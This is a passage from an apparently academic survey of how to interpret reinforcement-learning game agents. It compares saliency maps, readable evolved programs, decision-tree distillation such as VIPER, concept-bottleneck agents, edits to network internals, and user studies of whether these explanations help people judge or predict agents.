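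A researcher can recover the rule without reading it. One way is to record the signed score changes over many frames and plot them against the objects' positions. The ball's changes fall on a line with slope +1 and the paddle's on a line with slope −1, which together give $p - b$. Moving the objects is simpler. With the paddle in row 50, the action switches when the ball passes from row 49 to row 50. With the paddle in row 30, it switches when the ball passes from row 29 to row 30. Two sweeps like these are good evidence that the policy compares the two positions, at least for the positions tested, but a researcher has to suspect a relation between the objects before trying them.

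### What the maps leave out

If the made-up rule were reversed so that the agent avoided the ball, its unsigned maps would stay the same. More generally, Wilson (2023) writes in *Evolutionary Methods for Interpretable Control* that such methods explain what information an agent uses, but not how it uses it. Wilson acknowledges in the same slides that people can sometimes work out how through observation and expertise, citing the maps by Greydanus and colleagues as an example.

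An evolved Bowling controller in those slides is an example of what a reader can learn from the program instead. The controller divides the screen into a coarse grid and presses the action button when the bowler is in one cell, down when the ball is launched, and up when the ball is in either of two other cells. A map might highlight the bowler and the ball, but it wouldn't show which button goes with which cell.

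Some operations hardly show up on a map. Wilson describes an evolved program that classifies images of lymph-node tissue as benign or malignant. It relies heavily on the number of different values in the image's hue channel. Covering one patch lowers that number only if the patch contains a value that occurs nowhere else. An occlusion map could therefore be almost dark even though the program used every pixel to get the number.

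Reading this program also let the researchers predict a mistake. Because it judges the tissue as a whole, it will be overconfident that an image is benign if a single malignant nucleus sits in an otherwise white area. The program was easier to read than a neural network but less accurate, at 78% compared with 84.5%.

Maps that cover one object at a time can also miss a backup cue, because hiding either of two matching cues has little effect. In code, a reader can see the line that uses the opponent's paddle when the ball is missing.

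A map of the last frame also can't show how a program uses information from the past. The Freeway program, for example, detects whether the chicken has moved by comparing the position of the brightest pixel in the first two frames. Some CGP programs store a number from the previous step, which doesn't correspond to any part of the current image.

Some policies ignore the screen, like the one that fires from the corner in Centipede. An action map of such a policy is correctly blank. But the map in the row-42 example was also blank, so a blank map doesn't prove that the screen is irrelevant. Conversely, a map can highlight objects that don't affect the action. If "fire" always scores 1 and "left" scores between 0 and 0.5 depending on the screen, the agent always fires, but a map of the score for "left" would be full of bright objects.

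Wilson writes that these fixed patterns could be discovered only because the programs were readable, which seems too strong. Someone could also have discovered them by replacing the game screen with noise and seeing that the actions stayed the same. Reading the graph is quicker and gives certainty, whereas the noise test covers only the images tried.

### What the code leaves out

A program lists everything that could happen, though much of it may never happen in play. In the Freeway program, the comment on the "down" score reads "usually a very low value". A reader can't learn this from the functions alone, because it depends on what appears on the screen. The same is true of the comments that the strongest edge is "usually" the middle car and that a certain point is roughly the middle of the screen. Whoever wrote these comments must have watched the values while the program ran, or known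 the game well enough to guess.

The variable names also need checking, because a person, rather than evolution, chose the name `car_in_the_middle`. Someone also seems to have tidied the code for print, because the listing defines `output3` but later uses `output_3`, which would stop the program with an error.

One of the comments states that the "stay" test checks whether the middle car has passed the chicken's column. The code gets there by an odd route. It calculates the direction from the car to the center of the screen, treats that direction as if it were a position, and calculates the direction from the chicken to it. If the function simply subtracts one position from another, then, because the chicken never moves sideways, the test comes down to

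$$x_{\text{car}} \ge x_{\text{center}} - x_{\text{chicken}}$$

The right-hand side equals the chicken's own column only if the chicken is halfway between the left edge and the center, which is roughly where the player's chicken crosses. On this reading, the comment is true of Freeway as it stands but would be false if the chicken started somewhere else. A reader who followed every line could still miss this, because the comment matches what happens on the screen.

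Code also gives the action for only one frame at a time, and the combined effect of many actions depends on the game. Suppose the paddle in the ball-and-paddle policy moves 4 rows per step and the ball travels level along row 50. When the paddle reaches row 50, $b$ is not less than $p$, so the paddle moves down to row 54. Now $b$ is less than $p$, so it moves back up. The paddle alternates between the two rows until the ball arrives, and it hits the ball either at its center or 4 rows away, depending on the timing. In Pong, the point of contact affects the angle of the return. The code doesn't mention angles, but the agent might still win points with awkward shots, and an observer might think it has a talent for them.

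The environment can change how well an agent performs even when its code stays the same, as random frame-skipping did for Custode and Iacca's readable agents. A reader can see from a program that it uses the difference between two frames, but has to run it to measure how much an irregular gap between those frames hurts performance.

The code also doesn't show why evolution kept a particular step. One line in the Freeway program takes the exponential of a relative position and uses the result as the upper boundary of the area it searches. If the relative position is a fraction between 0 and 1, the exponential lies between 1 and 2.72, so the boundary barely moves and a constant might work just as well. The step may be useful in rare frames, it may be left over from an ancestor in which it mattered, or it may have come along by chance with a helpful mutation. A researcher can test whether the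 agent needs the step now by replacing it with a constant and replaying some games, but would need the records of the search to find out why it survived.

Paul, Plump and colleagues (2026), in *Can Explainability Metrics Improve Genetic Programming?*, tried to get explanations of this kind from programs evolved to play the number puzzle 2048. They analyzed the programs' structure and behavior and used the results to design a new mutation, which improved performance modestly. They say they have not yet met their broader explanatory goals. Being able to read the programs didn't make it easy to explain why some play better than others.

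### Using maps and traces to read a program

A run-time trace, which logs what each node outputs at every step of a game, fills many of these gaps. For the Freeway program, a reader could start by logging the three scores and counting how often each one is highest. If "up" is highest in nearly every frame, the reader could then study the frames where "stay" is highest. The trace would also show whether "down" is ever highest, and how close it comes when it isn't.

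A trace can make a single decision easy to follow. For the tissue classifier, Wilson shows the picture that each step produces from one image, ending in scores of 79 for benign and 90 for malignant, so a reader can see where the scores come from without running the filters by hand. The trace covers only that image, though, and another image might get the same answer for different reasons.

Saliency maps are more useful when they can be computed for a single node of the program, and not just for the final action. In Freeway, the position stored as `x_y_car` is supposed to be the middle car's. To check this, a researcher can cover parts of the second frame, which this node reads, and record how far the stored position moves. If the node is tracking the car, covering the car should move the position and covering most other things should not. Repeating this over a few hundred frames would show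 how often the node finds the car, and what it picks up instead when the car isn't the strongest edge.

The same method would make the two-way comparison in Pong clear. A map of the node that finds each object would light up on that object, the ball or the paddle, in all the frames where the whole-policy map showed only one of them. The maps then identify what each number refers to, and the code shows how the program compares the numbers. It helps to try two fills, because an object would stay dark if it were already in the row that the program reads when that object is missing.

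A reader can also test an interpretation by editing the program. If the middle car controls the pauses, forcing the "stay" test to return false should remove the pauses that depend on that car and leave the response to the top car unchanged. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses edits to repair Atari policies that had learned the wrong goal. An edit that changes the agent's play as predicted is better evidence for an interpretation than a comment that sounds right, and it is much easier to make in 36 lines of code than in a network's weights.

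## Can a neural network policy be read as well?

Most agents that act from images are neural networks, and nobody can trace a decision through 1.7 million unlabeled weights the way a reader can trace one through 36 lines of code. Researchers have tried three ways around this. They train a readable model to copy the network, build agents whose decisions must pass through named quantities, or study the numbers inside the network and change them to see what happens.

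### Copying a network into a decision tree

Distillation trains a second model to imitate the trained network. This model is usually a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. The simplest approach is to record the network's games and fit a tree to the pairs of states and actions. Such a tree tends to fail in play, because its first mistake takes it to a state the network never reached, and the recording has no example of what to do there.

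An older algorithm called DAGGER solves this by letting the pupil play while the teacher marks its work. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, built their method VIPER on it:

1. The network plays some games, and the software records each state with the network's action.
2. The software fits a tree to the records.
3. The tree plays. In every state it reaches, the network supplies the action it would have taken.
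4. The software adds these states to the records, fits a new tree to all of them and goes back to step 3.
5. After the last round, the researchers keep the tree that did best in testing.

VIPER's own contribution is to make some states count for more than others. It draws the training examples with a probability proportional to

$$\tilde{\ell}(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the gap between the value of the state under the teacher's policy and the value of the worst action. Suppose the ball in Pong is far away and the three Q-values are 0.60, 0.59 and 0.58. The weight is 0.02. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the Q-values might be 0.6, −0.3 and −0.9, which gives a weight of 1.5. The second state is 75 times as likely to appear in the sample, so the tree spends its questions where a mistake would be costly.

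For Pong, the teacher was a DQN that plays from images and averaged a perfect 21 points over 50 games. The tree received the ball's position and velocity and the motion of its own paddle. After 80 rounds it had 769 nodes and also averaged 21. Without the weighting, a tree needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. But *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* reports that weighted and unweighted trees of the same size scored about the same on the original Atari Pong. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) adds that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

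A person can't take in 769 nodes. Much of the tree's size comes from limiting each test to a single number, as in "is the ball above row 40?". The rule "move up if the ball is above the paddle" depends on the difference between two numbers, so a tree that tests them one at a time has to approximate a diagonal line with a staircase. On a screen with 84 rows, copying the rule exactly takes at least 167 endpoints, compared with two for a tree that can test whether the ball's row minus the paddle's row is below zero.

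INTERPRETER, the method in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies*, allows such differences and prints the tree as Python code. Using coordinates from the console's memory, programs of only 16 nodes outscored their neural teachers on Pong, Asterix and Space Invaders, and programs of 64 nodes matched or beat them on six of eight Atari games. Trees without differences scored far below the teacher in all the researchers' tests on individual games. Even the 64-node trees with differences failed on Tennis and a simulated walking robot. Kohler and colleagues later compared small programs distilled from expert networks and found that no single type of program offers the best balance of readability and performance across tasks.

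Another advantage of small trees is that software can prove things about them, which was the main purpose of VIPER. Bastani and colleagues wrote a simplified Pong in which the opponent is a wall, and distilled a network into a tree of 31 nodes. The network and the tree both played perfectly in 50 test games. A theorem prover then searched all allowed starting positions and found one, with the ball near the edge of the screen, from which the tree's paddle oscillates and can miss. They repaired the tree by adding one question at the top, and the prover confirmed in under five seconds that no failures remained.

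The original network didn't fail from that starting position, so the tree and the network were different policies even though both had perfect scores. Bastani and colleagues point out that they couldn't tell whether the network failed elsewhere. The proof covers only the tree, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the tree instead of the network.

### What an agreement rate can hide

If the tree is meant to explain the network rather than replace it, how often it picks the same action as the network matters more than its score. Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, measured this for 13 games. They trained an ordinary decision tree to imitate Rainbow, a strong descendant of DQN. Their program finds objects in the screen image rather than in the console's memory. It treats the most common color as background, groups touching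 pixels of the same color into sprites, and lists each sprite's position and velocity.

They trained the tree on 25 games that differed in how long the agent waited before its first move, and tested it on five games with longer waits. They repeated this with sticky actions. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Game | Agreement in new games | Agreement with sticky actions | Agent changed its action when key sprites were altered |
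|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 97.4 | 98.5 | 94.6 |
| Breakout | 98.2 | 96.3 | 92.5 |
| Pong | 90.0 | 83.6 | 92.8 |
| Seaquest | 99.0 | 72.6 | 76.8 |
| Asterix | 95.7 | 66.9 | 40.6 |
| Space Invaders | 99.5 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
| Boxing | 58.0 | 76.2 | 86.0 |

Some of the figures in the first column are probably inflated. Without sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action, the games are deterministic. Two games that differ only in the opening delay may then play out similarly, and a tree can do well by memorizing them. The figure for Space Invaders drops from 99.5% to 65.3% when sticky actions make the games differ more.

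The Breakout tree illustrates a more basic problem, which is that a tree can predict an agent's actions without explaining them. The questions in its top three levels are all about the paddle's position and velocity, and one of its rules is to keep moving left if the paddle is already moving left. The researchers consider this intuitive, but the paddle's velocity reflects what the agent has just done. If an agent changes direction on one frame in ten, a tree that always predicts the previous direction will be right 90% of the time without explaining why the agent turns.

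A surrogate tree can predict the agent's action correctly for the wrong reasons, so Sieusahai and Guzdial also tested whether the agent relies on the same sprites as the surrogate. They replaced the single tree with a set of 100 trees and found the 10% of sprites that mattered most to each prediction. They then swapped those sprites' values with values from other states to change the prediction as much as possible, and showed the agent the altered state. On average across the games, the agent changed its action 72% of the time.

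This is better evidence than agreement alone, because it involves an intervention. But like a saliency map, it is only evidence about *which* objects matter. Sieusahai and Guzdial counted any change of action as a success, even if the surrogate didn't predict the new action. The network may also have reacted to how unfamiliar the rearranged screens were. A control that altered the same number of unimportant sprites would help separate these effects.

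Bastani and colleagues prove that ranking two copies by how often they agree with the teacher can even put the worse one first. In a version of their example with concrete numbers, an agent starts in the middle of a long corridor. The teacher walks left, turns down a side passage at the 99th square and collects 300 points. One copy always goes left, so it agrees with the teacher in 99 of the 100 squares it visits, but it misses the turn and gets nothing. Another copy always goes right and collects 299.5 points at the far end, almost as many as the teacher, although it agrees with the teacher in only one square out of 100.

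The second copy scores well but would be useless as an explanation. The first would be misleading, because the only square it gets wrong is the one that shows the purpose of the teacher's behavior. VIPER reduces this problem by giving critical states more weight, but it can't help when the pupil lacks the relevant input. The VIPER tree for Atari Pong received no information about the opponent's paddle, so even if the DQN had relied entirely on that paddle, the tree would have had to express the behavior in terms of the ball.

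The same split between agreement and performance appeared on Atari when *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended SILVER, a method designed for simple tasks with two actions. SILVER is based on Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the policy's output when that feature is added to a set of other features, taken over all possible sets.

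In the Atari version, the network condenses each stack of frames into 16 numbers, and the software computes their Shapley values for states from 1,000 games. It sorts the states into as many clusters as there are actions and looks for a state about halfway between each pair of clusters. It then runs the network on each of these halfway states to get an action, and fits a decision tree or a regression formula to the resulting actions. The original SILVER instead inferred the action from the nearest clusters, which becomes ambiguous when there are many clusters.

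Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which gives 36 pairs of clusters and so only 36 labeled states from which to reconstruct the policy. One surrogate for that game matched its network on 82.9% of states but played badly. In Road Runner, a tree matched its network on only 54.7% of states but outscored it, so it is hard to say that the tree explains the network. The same caution applies to *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in which Verma, Murali and colleagues searched for readable programs close to a neural network's driving policy in a car-racing simulator. Their programs could drive more smoothly than the network and transfer more easily to new settings. This is a good reason to use the programs, but it also suggests that their policy differs from the network's.

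The SILVER trees are also hard to interpret. Every step is explicit, but the 16 features came out of a neural network and nobody knows what they stand for. One path for Ms. Pac-Man checks that feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, that feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and that feature 2 is at most 6,694.608, then chooses action 7. The linear formulas are even harder to make sense of. One of them treats the action numbers as quantities and gives 6.37, which is rounded down to action 6, although the numbering of joystick positions is arbitrary. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the features lack meaning and hope to describe them using models that process both images and text.

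### Agents that can only use named concepts

A concept bottleneck avoids this by fixing the meanings in advance. It is a stage in the middle of a model that passes on only quantities a person has defined. The agents built by Delfosse and colleagues, whose Pong shortcut was described earlier, have two such stages. The first turns the frames into a list of objects with properties such as position and size. The second computes a fixed set of relations between objects, including distance along each axis and speed. Only these numbers reach the part that picks the action.

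That last part begins as a small neural network with two layers of 64 units, trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. VIPER then converts it into a tree. The readable policy is still a copy, so the points above about agreement apply to it too. But the original network had only named inputs, so every cue it used is also available to the tree. In Skiing, for example, one decision is to turn right because the skier is more than 15 pixels horizontally from the left flag.

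The researchers hadn't expected the Pong tree to compare the heights of the two paddles. They suggest that the agent relied more on the paddle than on the ball because the ball flickers on the Atari screen, while the paddle is always visible.

This discovery shows how a readable agent can be useful for understanding an unreadable one. The tree gave the researchers the idea of hiding the opponent from ordinary pixel networks, which then failed as well. Blüml and colleagues later ran the version in which the opponent freezes after returning the ball, on six kinds of pixel agent. The scores are averages of the middle half of the games:

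| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent freezes |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six lose badly. IMPALA, which has a different and more complex network, drops so little that the difference could be chance. It was also a mediocre player to begin with. Still, its result means learning Pong from pixels doesn't have to produce this shortcut, so we can't assume a given agent has it without running the test.

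The saliency maps of the failing agents correctly highlighted the opponent's paddle. The error was made by people, who saw three sensible objects highlighted and assumed the agents followed the sensible rule. The shortcut also suggests another explanation for the older Pong maps by Greydanus and colleagues, in which the approaching ball was not highlighted. Their agent may have been able to rely on the opponent's paddle when the ball was blurred. The maps can't confirm this, but they don't rule it out.

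JAXtari, the set of rewritten games from Delfosse and colleagues, now makes a cleaner experiment easy to run. It has a built-in option that makes the opponent in Pong move at random. The opponent's paddle stays visible and keeps moving, so the screen looks more normal than one with a missing or frozen paddle, but the paddle's height no longer indicates the ball's height. The experiment would measure how often the agent returns the ball, because the score could mislead when a random opponent is also easier to beat.

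Named concepts also make the shortcut easy to fix. The researchers either deleted the opponent from the list of objects or kept the list unchanged and gave the agent a small extra reward for staying level with the ball. Agents trained either way didn't rely on the opponent. Such guidance can backfire, though. In Boxing, the average score fell from 97.1 to 69.0 when the researchers removed concepts they thought unimportant.

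The main weakness is that people have to choose the objects and relations used to describe the game. Lists of objects and distances describe the walls of Ms. Pac-Man's maze poorly, which Delfosse and colleagues name as a limit of the approach. Without the predefined relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games, whereas the neural versions did worse in only one, because a network can work out distances for itself. An agent that takes objects as input can also still learn the wrong things about them. In Blüml and colleagues' tests, the tree-based agents lost less than 30% of their performance on 9 of 15 altered games, better than the pixel agents, but most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops.

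### Sorting a network's internal states

None of this shows how the pixel network itself works. Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) made an early attempt to show this for DQNs in *Graying the black box*. They recorded the 512 numbers in the last hidden layer for 120,000 game states, then used t-SNE to plot each state as a point on a flat map. t-SNE places states close together if the network represents them similarly, even if the screens look different. They colored the points by hand-coded features, such as the ball's direction or the oxygen level, and described the clusters.

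In Breakout, three clusters contained states in which the agent was digging a tunnel on the left side of the wall. They differed in the ball's position and direction. Once the agent entered this group of clusters, it stayed there until the tunnel was open, and the estimated value rose as the last bricks disappeared. It then moved to other clusters, where the ball bounced above and below the wall. Another cluster contained states in which an emulator bug let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The agent valued these states as highly as those with a finished tunnel, so the clusters grouped states by what was about to happen in the game as well as by what was on the screen.

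The Seaquest map split mainly by oxygen level and by whether the submarine had picked up a diver. The agent never collected more than two divers, although the large bonus requires six. In Pac-Man, the agent picked up the four bonus items in a fixed order and at very regular times, which suggested that it followed a route based on locations.

Unlike a saliency map, these maps cover many steps of play, and the agent's habit of digging on the left fits the later experiments on moved tunnels. But Zahavy and colleagues list "analyze manually" as a step, and a person chooses the coloring features and decides where one cluster ends. Above all, they only observed the activations. The map would look the same if the network's last layer tracked the oxygen level but the network hardly used it to choose actions.

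### Testing an interpretation by editing the network

To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and watch how the behavior changes. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding RL Vision* for CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels and a coin at the end of each. They grouped the channels of one convolutional layer, which are the grids of numbers its filters produce, into a handful of directions. They then looked at the image patches that activated each direction most, and could label some directions as detectors for coins, saws or enemies moving left. Finally, they calculated how much each direction contributed to the critic's estimate of the state's value.

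So far this is a saliency map with labels. To test a label, the researchers edited the network's weights to remove the corresponding direction. With the saw direction removed, the agent died on saws far more often, while its deaths from other causes barely changed. This is strong evidence that the label was right and that the agent used the feature to survive. However, the edited agent still avoided visible saws better than the original agent avoided saws that had been made invisible, so some information about saws must have been getting through by another path.

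A feature with a convincing label can still leave the agent's goal unclear. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so a coin detector that raises the expected reward doesn't show whether the agent is pursuing the coin or the end of the level. Delfosse and colleagues cite a later experiment in which researchers moved the coin, and the agents ignored it and ran to the end as usual.

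Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with a similar problem. It had learned to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese that was always near the top right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found 11 channels in a middle layer whose activity was strongest at the position of the cheese. When they raised the activity in one of these channels at a different position, the mouse tended to go there, even though there was no cheese there. Copying in the channels' activity from a maze with the cheese in another place had a similar effect.

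They describe this as partial control. It worked better for some target positions than for others, and the agent still tended to head for the corner. Even so, the result is more specific than anything a map of the image could provide. Covering the cheese shows that it matters, but moving its internal marker shows that the rest of the network takes its destination from these channels and that this destination can be changed.

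There is evidence of something closer to a strategy in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent whose recurrent memory is laid out like the board. They trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to predict from this memory the direction from which the player would next step onto each square and the direction in which a box would next leave it. The probes succeeded many moves ahead, so the memory contained something like a route drawn on the board.

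A successful probe shows only that the information is present, the same limit as with Zahavy and colleagues' clusters. So the researchers used the directions the probes had learned to write a different route into the agent's memory. In levels designed for this test, the agent usually followed the inserted route, even when a shorter one was available. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) traced part of the mechanism in a similar network. They found channels that represent moves in particular directions, and filters that extend a path square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

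Here the explanation covers a sequence of future moves, and when the experimenters changed the plan, the behavior changed with it. But Sokoban suits the method unusually well because its board is a grid, the network's memory has the same layout, and it is fairly obvious what to ask about each square. Nobody has a ready-made list of questions for a camera image of a kitchen.

Researchers have begun to edit robot policies. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) examined two large models that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. These models were developed from language models, so the researchers could match some internal directions to words, including words for speed and for up and down. Strengthening those directions while the model was running changed how the robot moved, in simulation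 and on a real arm. The models had learned mostly from demonstrations rather than by trial and error, but the technique doesn't depend on that. It identifies some of the internal directions that affect movement, but doesn't recover the rule by which the network decides, from the camera image, when to speed up or where to reach.

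## Do these explanations help people judge or predict an agent?

An explanation can match an agent's computation and still be useless to the reader. User studies test usefulness by giving people an explanation and then a task, such as choosing the better of two agents, predicting the next action or describing the agent's strategy. Such studies are fairly rare. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents, only 16 of which included a user study.

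### Choosing the better agent

Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one trained to read the hint pixels and a sound one that had to watch the game. The students then saw the same videos with blur maps laid over them. Both times, they chose the agent with the more robust strategy:

| | Sound agent | Hint-reading agent | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video alone | 35.5% | 48.4% | 16.1% |
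| Video with maps | 58.1% | 25.8% | 16.1% |

The rise for the sound agent amounts to seven students. Before seeing the maps, 68% of students said the hint-reading agent relied on the ball, and afterwards 68% named the hint pixels. But everyone watched the plain videos first, so some of the change could come from a second viewing, or from guessing that the maps were meant to change the answer. The hint pixels were also an easy cue, since nobody needs to understand Breakout to be suspicious of dots that aren't part of the game. A map of the Pong shortcut would be a harder test, because it highlights three objects it makes sense to watch.

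People can also choose well without a map if they see the right moments of play. Huber, Weitz and André (2021) summarize two earlier experiments with HIGHLIGHTS, a program that picks short clips from an agent's games. It rates the importance of each state by the gap between the best and worst Q-values,

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

and keeps clips around the highest-rated states, where a wrong action would cost the most. The experiments had 40 and 48 participants, who compared Ms. Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training. They picked the better player significantly more often from these clips than from clips of randomly chosen moments.

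Asking people which agent is better also requires a clear criterion for "better". *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested counterfactual images, which are altered screens on which the agent would act differently. One of its Pac-Man agents averaged 2,036 points and survived for 708 steps, while another, trained to avoid ghosts, averaged 944 points and survived for 6,490 steps. Unless people are told whether score or survival matters, they could understand both agents well and still choose the "wrong" one.

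### Predicting the next move

Iyer and colleagues found that their object maps and plain screenshots helped people equally in predicting what a Pac-Man agent would do. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested prediction in more detail in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They built a small strategy game in which the agent has to attack one of four objects, and recruited 124 people with no training in AI. One group saw only the game, and the other three also saw saliency maps, reward bars or both. The researchers made the maps by changing properties of whole objects, such as turning an enemy into a friend, rather than by covering patches of the screen.

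Reward bars split a Q-value into one part for each kind of reward $c$:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose attacking a fort is worth +120 for damage to enemies and −60 for harm to friends, while attacking a tank is worth +50 and 0. The bars show that the agent prefers the fort, by 60 to 50, despite the harm to friends. Researchers have to train the agent to predict these parts of the reward separately, so reward bars are built into the agent rather than added after training.

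At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the target first and saw the explanation afterwards. The study therefore tested whether explanations of past decisions help people predict later ones. No explanation was best throughout, and no group clearly improved with practice:

- In four decisions, at least 75% of the people without any explanation were right, so there was little left to explain.
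- In three decisions, people with both explanations did worst and people with neither did best. In one of these, "it attacks the enemy with the lowest health" was enough to get the right answer, but some people with both explanations tried to take account of everything they had seen.
- In two decisions, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group beat the 25% expected from guessing.

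People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

Maps have been more successful as hints. Puri and colleagues gave chess players puzzles with saliency maps and found that SARFA's maps helped more than older kinds. But this tests whether a map helps a player understand the chess position, not the engine.

### Describing a strategy

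At the end of the session, Anderson and colleagues asked participants to describe how the agent made its decisions, and scored the answers against a list of concepts. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither ($p = 0.005$), even though seeing both had hindered some predictions. The reward bars probably contributed more than the maps. Comparing everyone who saw the bars with everyone who didn't gives $p = 0.012$, while the same comparison for the maps gives $p = 0.086$.

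The bars also helped a few people find a flaw. The agent's Q-values included large penalties for attacking its own side, left over from training, when it had sometimes done so at random. After training, it attacked friends only when it had no other choice. Eight people noticed this flaw, and all eight had seen the bars. The evidence for a special benefit of maps is weaker. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to be destroyed, 10 had seen maps, but so had about half of all participants, so this could easily be chance.

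Huber and colleagues tested whether maps help people who already see well-chosen clips. They trained one Pac-Man agent on the normal score, one that earned rewards only for power pills, and one with an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. The 133 participants watched clips of either typical or important moments, with or without relevance maps. They then described each agent's strategy and chose up to three objects that mattered most to it. The table gives p-values for the choice of objects and for satisfaction:

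| Comparison | Choosing objects | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Important or typical moments, without maps | 0.008 | 0.021 |
| Important or typical moments, with maps | 0.00003 | 0.035 |
| Maps or no maps, typical moments | 0.965 | 0.677 |
| Maps or no maps, important moments | 0.514 | 0.710 |

Clips of important moments clearly helped, and adding maps had no detectable benefit. If the tests were one-sided, as the paper's labels suggest, the value of 0.965 means people who saw typical moments did worse with the maps. Flaws in the maps may partly explain these results. A sanity check in the same paper found that the maps did not sufficiently reflect the network's last layers, so people may have read them correctly and still learned little about the agent's choices.

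*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) used a similar design with reward bars instead of maps. *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) draws on three studies, of maps, reward bars and counterfactual images, and concludes that explanations built into an agent outperformed post hoc ones. The built-in explanations were reward bars, so this isn't evidence that people can use program graphs.

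### Explanations that people like

The thesis *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025) proposes explaining a decision with short videos of what the agent did in similar situations. One version finds the most similar earlier screen and plays what came next. Another shows an example of the "skill" the agent seems to be using, and a third adds a human-written caption describing the skill.

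Twenty-six university students rated these videos and two kinds of saliency map for agents playing Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. On a scale from 1 to 5, the captioned videos averaged 4.0, the other videos averaged 3.5 and 3.3, and Grad-CAM and the blur maps each averaged 2.5. In direct comparisons, students preferred the videos to the maps 83% of the time. The results for individual pairs are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that only a few students judged each pair.

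Students gave their highest ratings to captions for skills that may not have been distinct behaviors. Towers used a clustering program to divide play into these skills, then measured how much of their action sequences two examples had in common, from 0 to 1. For Breakout skills that a person had labeled, two examples of the same skill scored between 0.49 and 0.56, and examples of different skills scored between 0.33 and 0.41. The program's skills showed no such pattern. Two examples of its first skill scored 0.60, but an example of the first and one of the second scored 0.64. Towers also acknowledges that the survey measured preference, not understanding.

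Towers and colleagues then ran a study with right and wrong answers. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards, for eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, or losing a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 people saw 16 screens with an explanation and chose the agent's goal from the four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Ratings are again out of 5:

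| Explanation | Correct | Answers given with confidence | Correct among those | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Summary of predicted rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood a sentence such as "move left" almost as well as a video, but they chose the right goal only about half as often with the sentence. The summary of predicted rewards received the lowest rating but had the second-highest accuracy. Nearly all of its advantage came from the agent trained to lose a life, the only one that received negative rewards. For the other three goals, people who saw the summary did little better than guessing.

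People were confident in almost half of their answers about SARFA maps, but those answers were no more accurate than guesses. For the agent trained to lose a life, people answered 37% of the time that it was eating dots, and only 16% of answers were correct. Across all four explanations, people with some AI experience were right 33% of the time, and people without it 36%. Towers and colleagues see the same combination of high confidence and poor performance in the earlier studies of counterfactual images and reward bars.

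The test put the maps at a disadvantage, because a video shows many screens and SARFA explains only one action on one screen. A fairer comparison would add maps to the same video. Huber and colleagues did something close to this with a different kind of map, and they found no benefit either.

### Estimating readability without readers

Researchers often argue that programs are easier to understand because they are simulatable. Kohler and colleagues split this idea into how hard it is for a person to work out one action by hand and how hard it is to read the whole policy.

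One of their examples is a policy for Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The policy receives the car's position $x$ and velocity $v$, calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{push left} &= 0.969x - 30.830v + 0.575\\
\text{do nothing} &= -0.205x + 22.592v - 0.630\\
\text{push right} &= -0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054
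\end{aligned}$$

At $x = -0.5$ and $v = 0.02$, with the car rolling right, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes right. With $v = -0.02$ they are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. A reader can work out these actions with a calculator. The policy seems to push in the direction the car is already moving, which builds up speed, but a reader has to infer this from the formulas and then check it at other positions and speeds.

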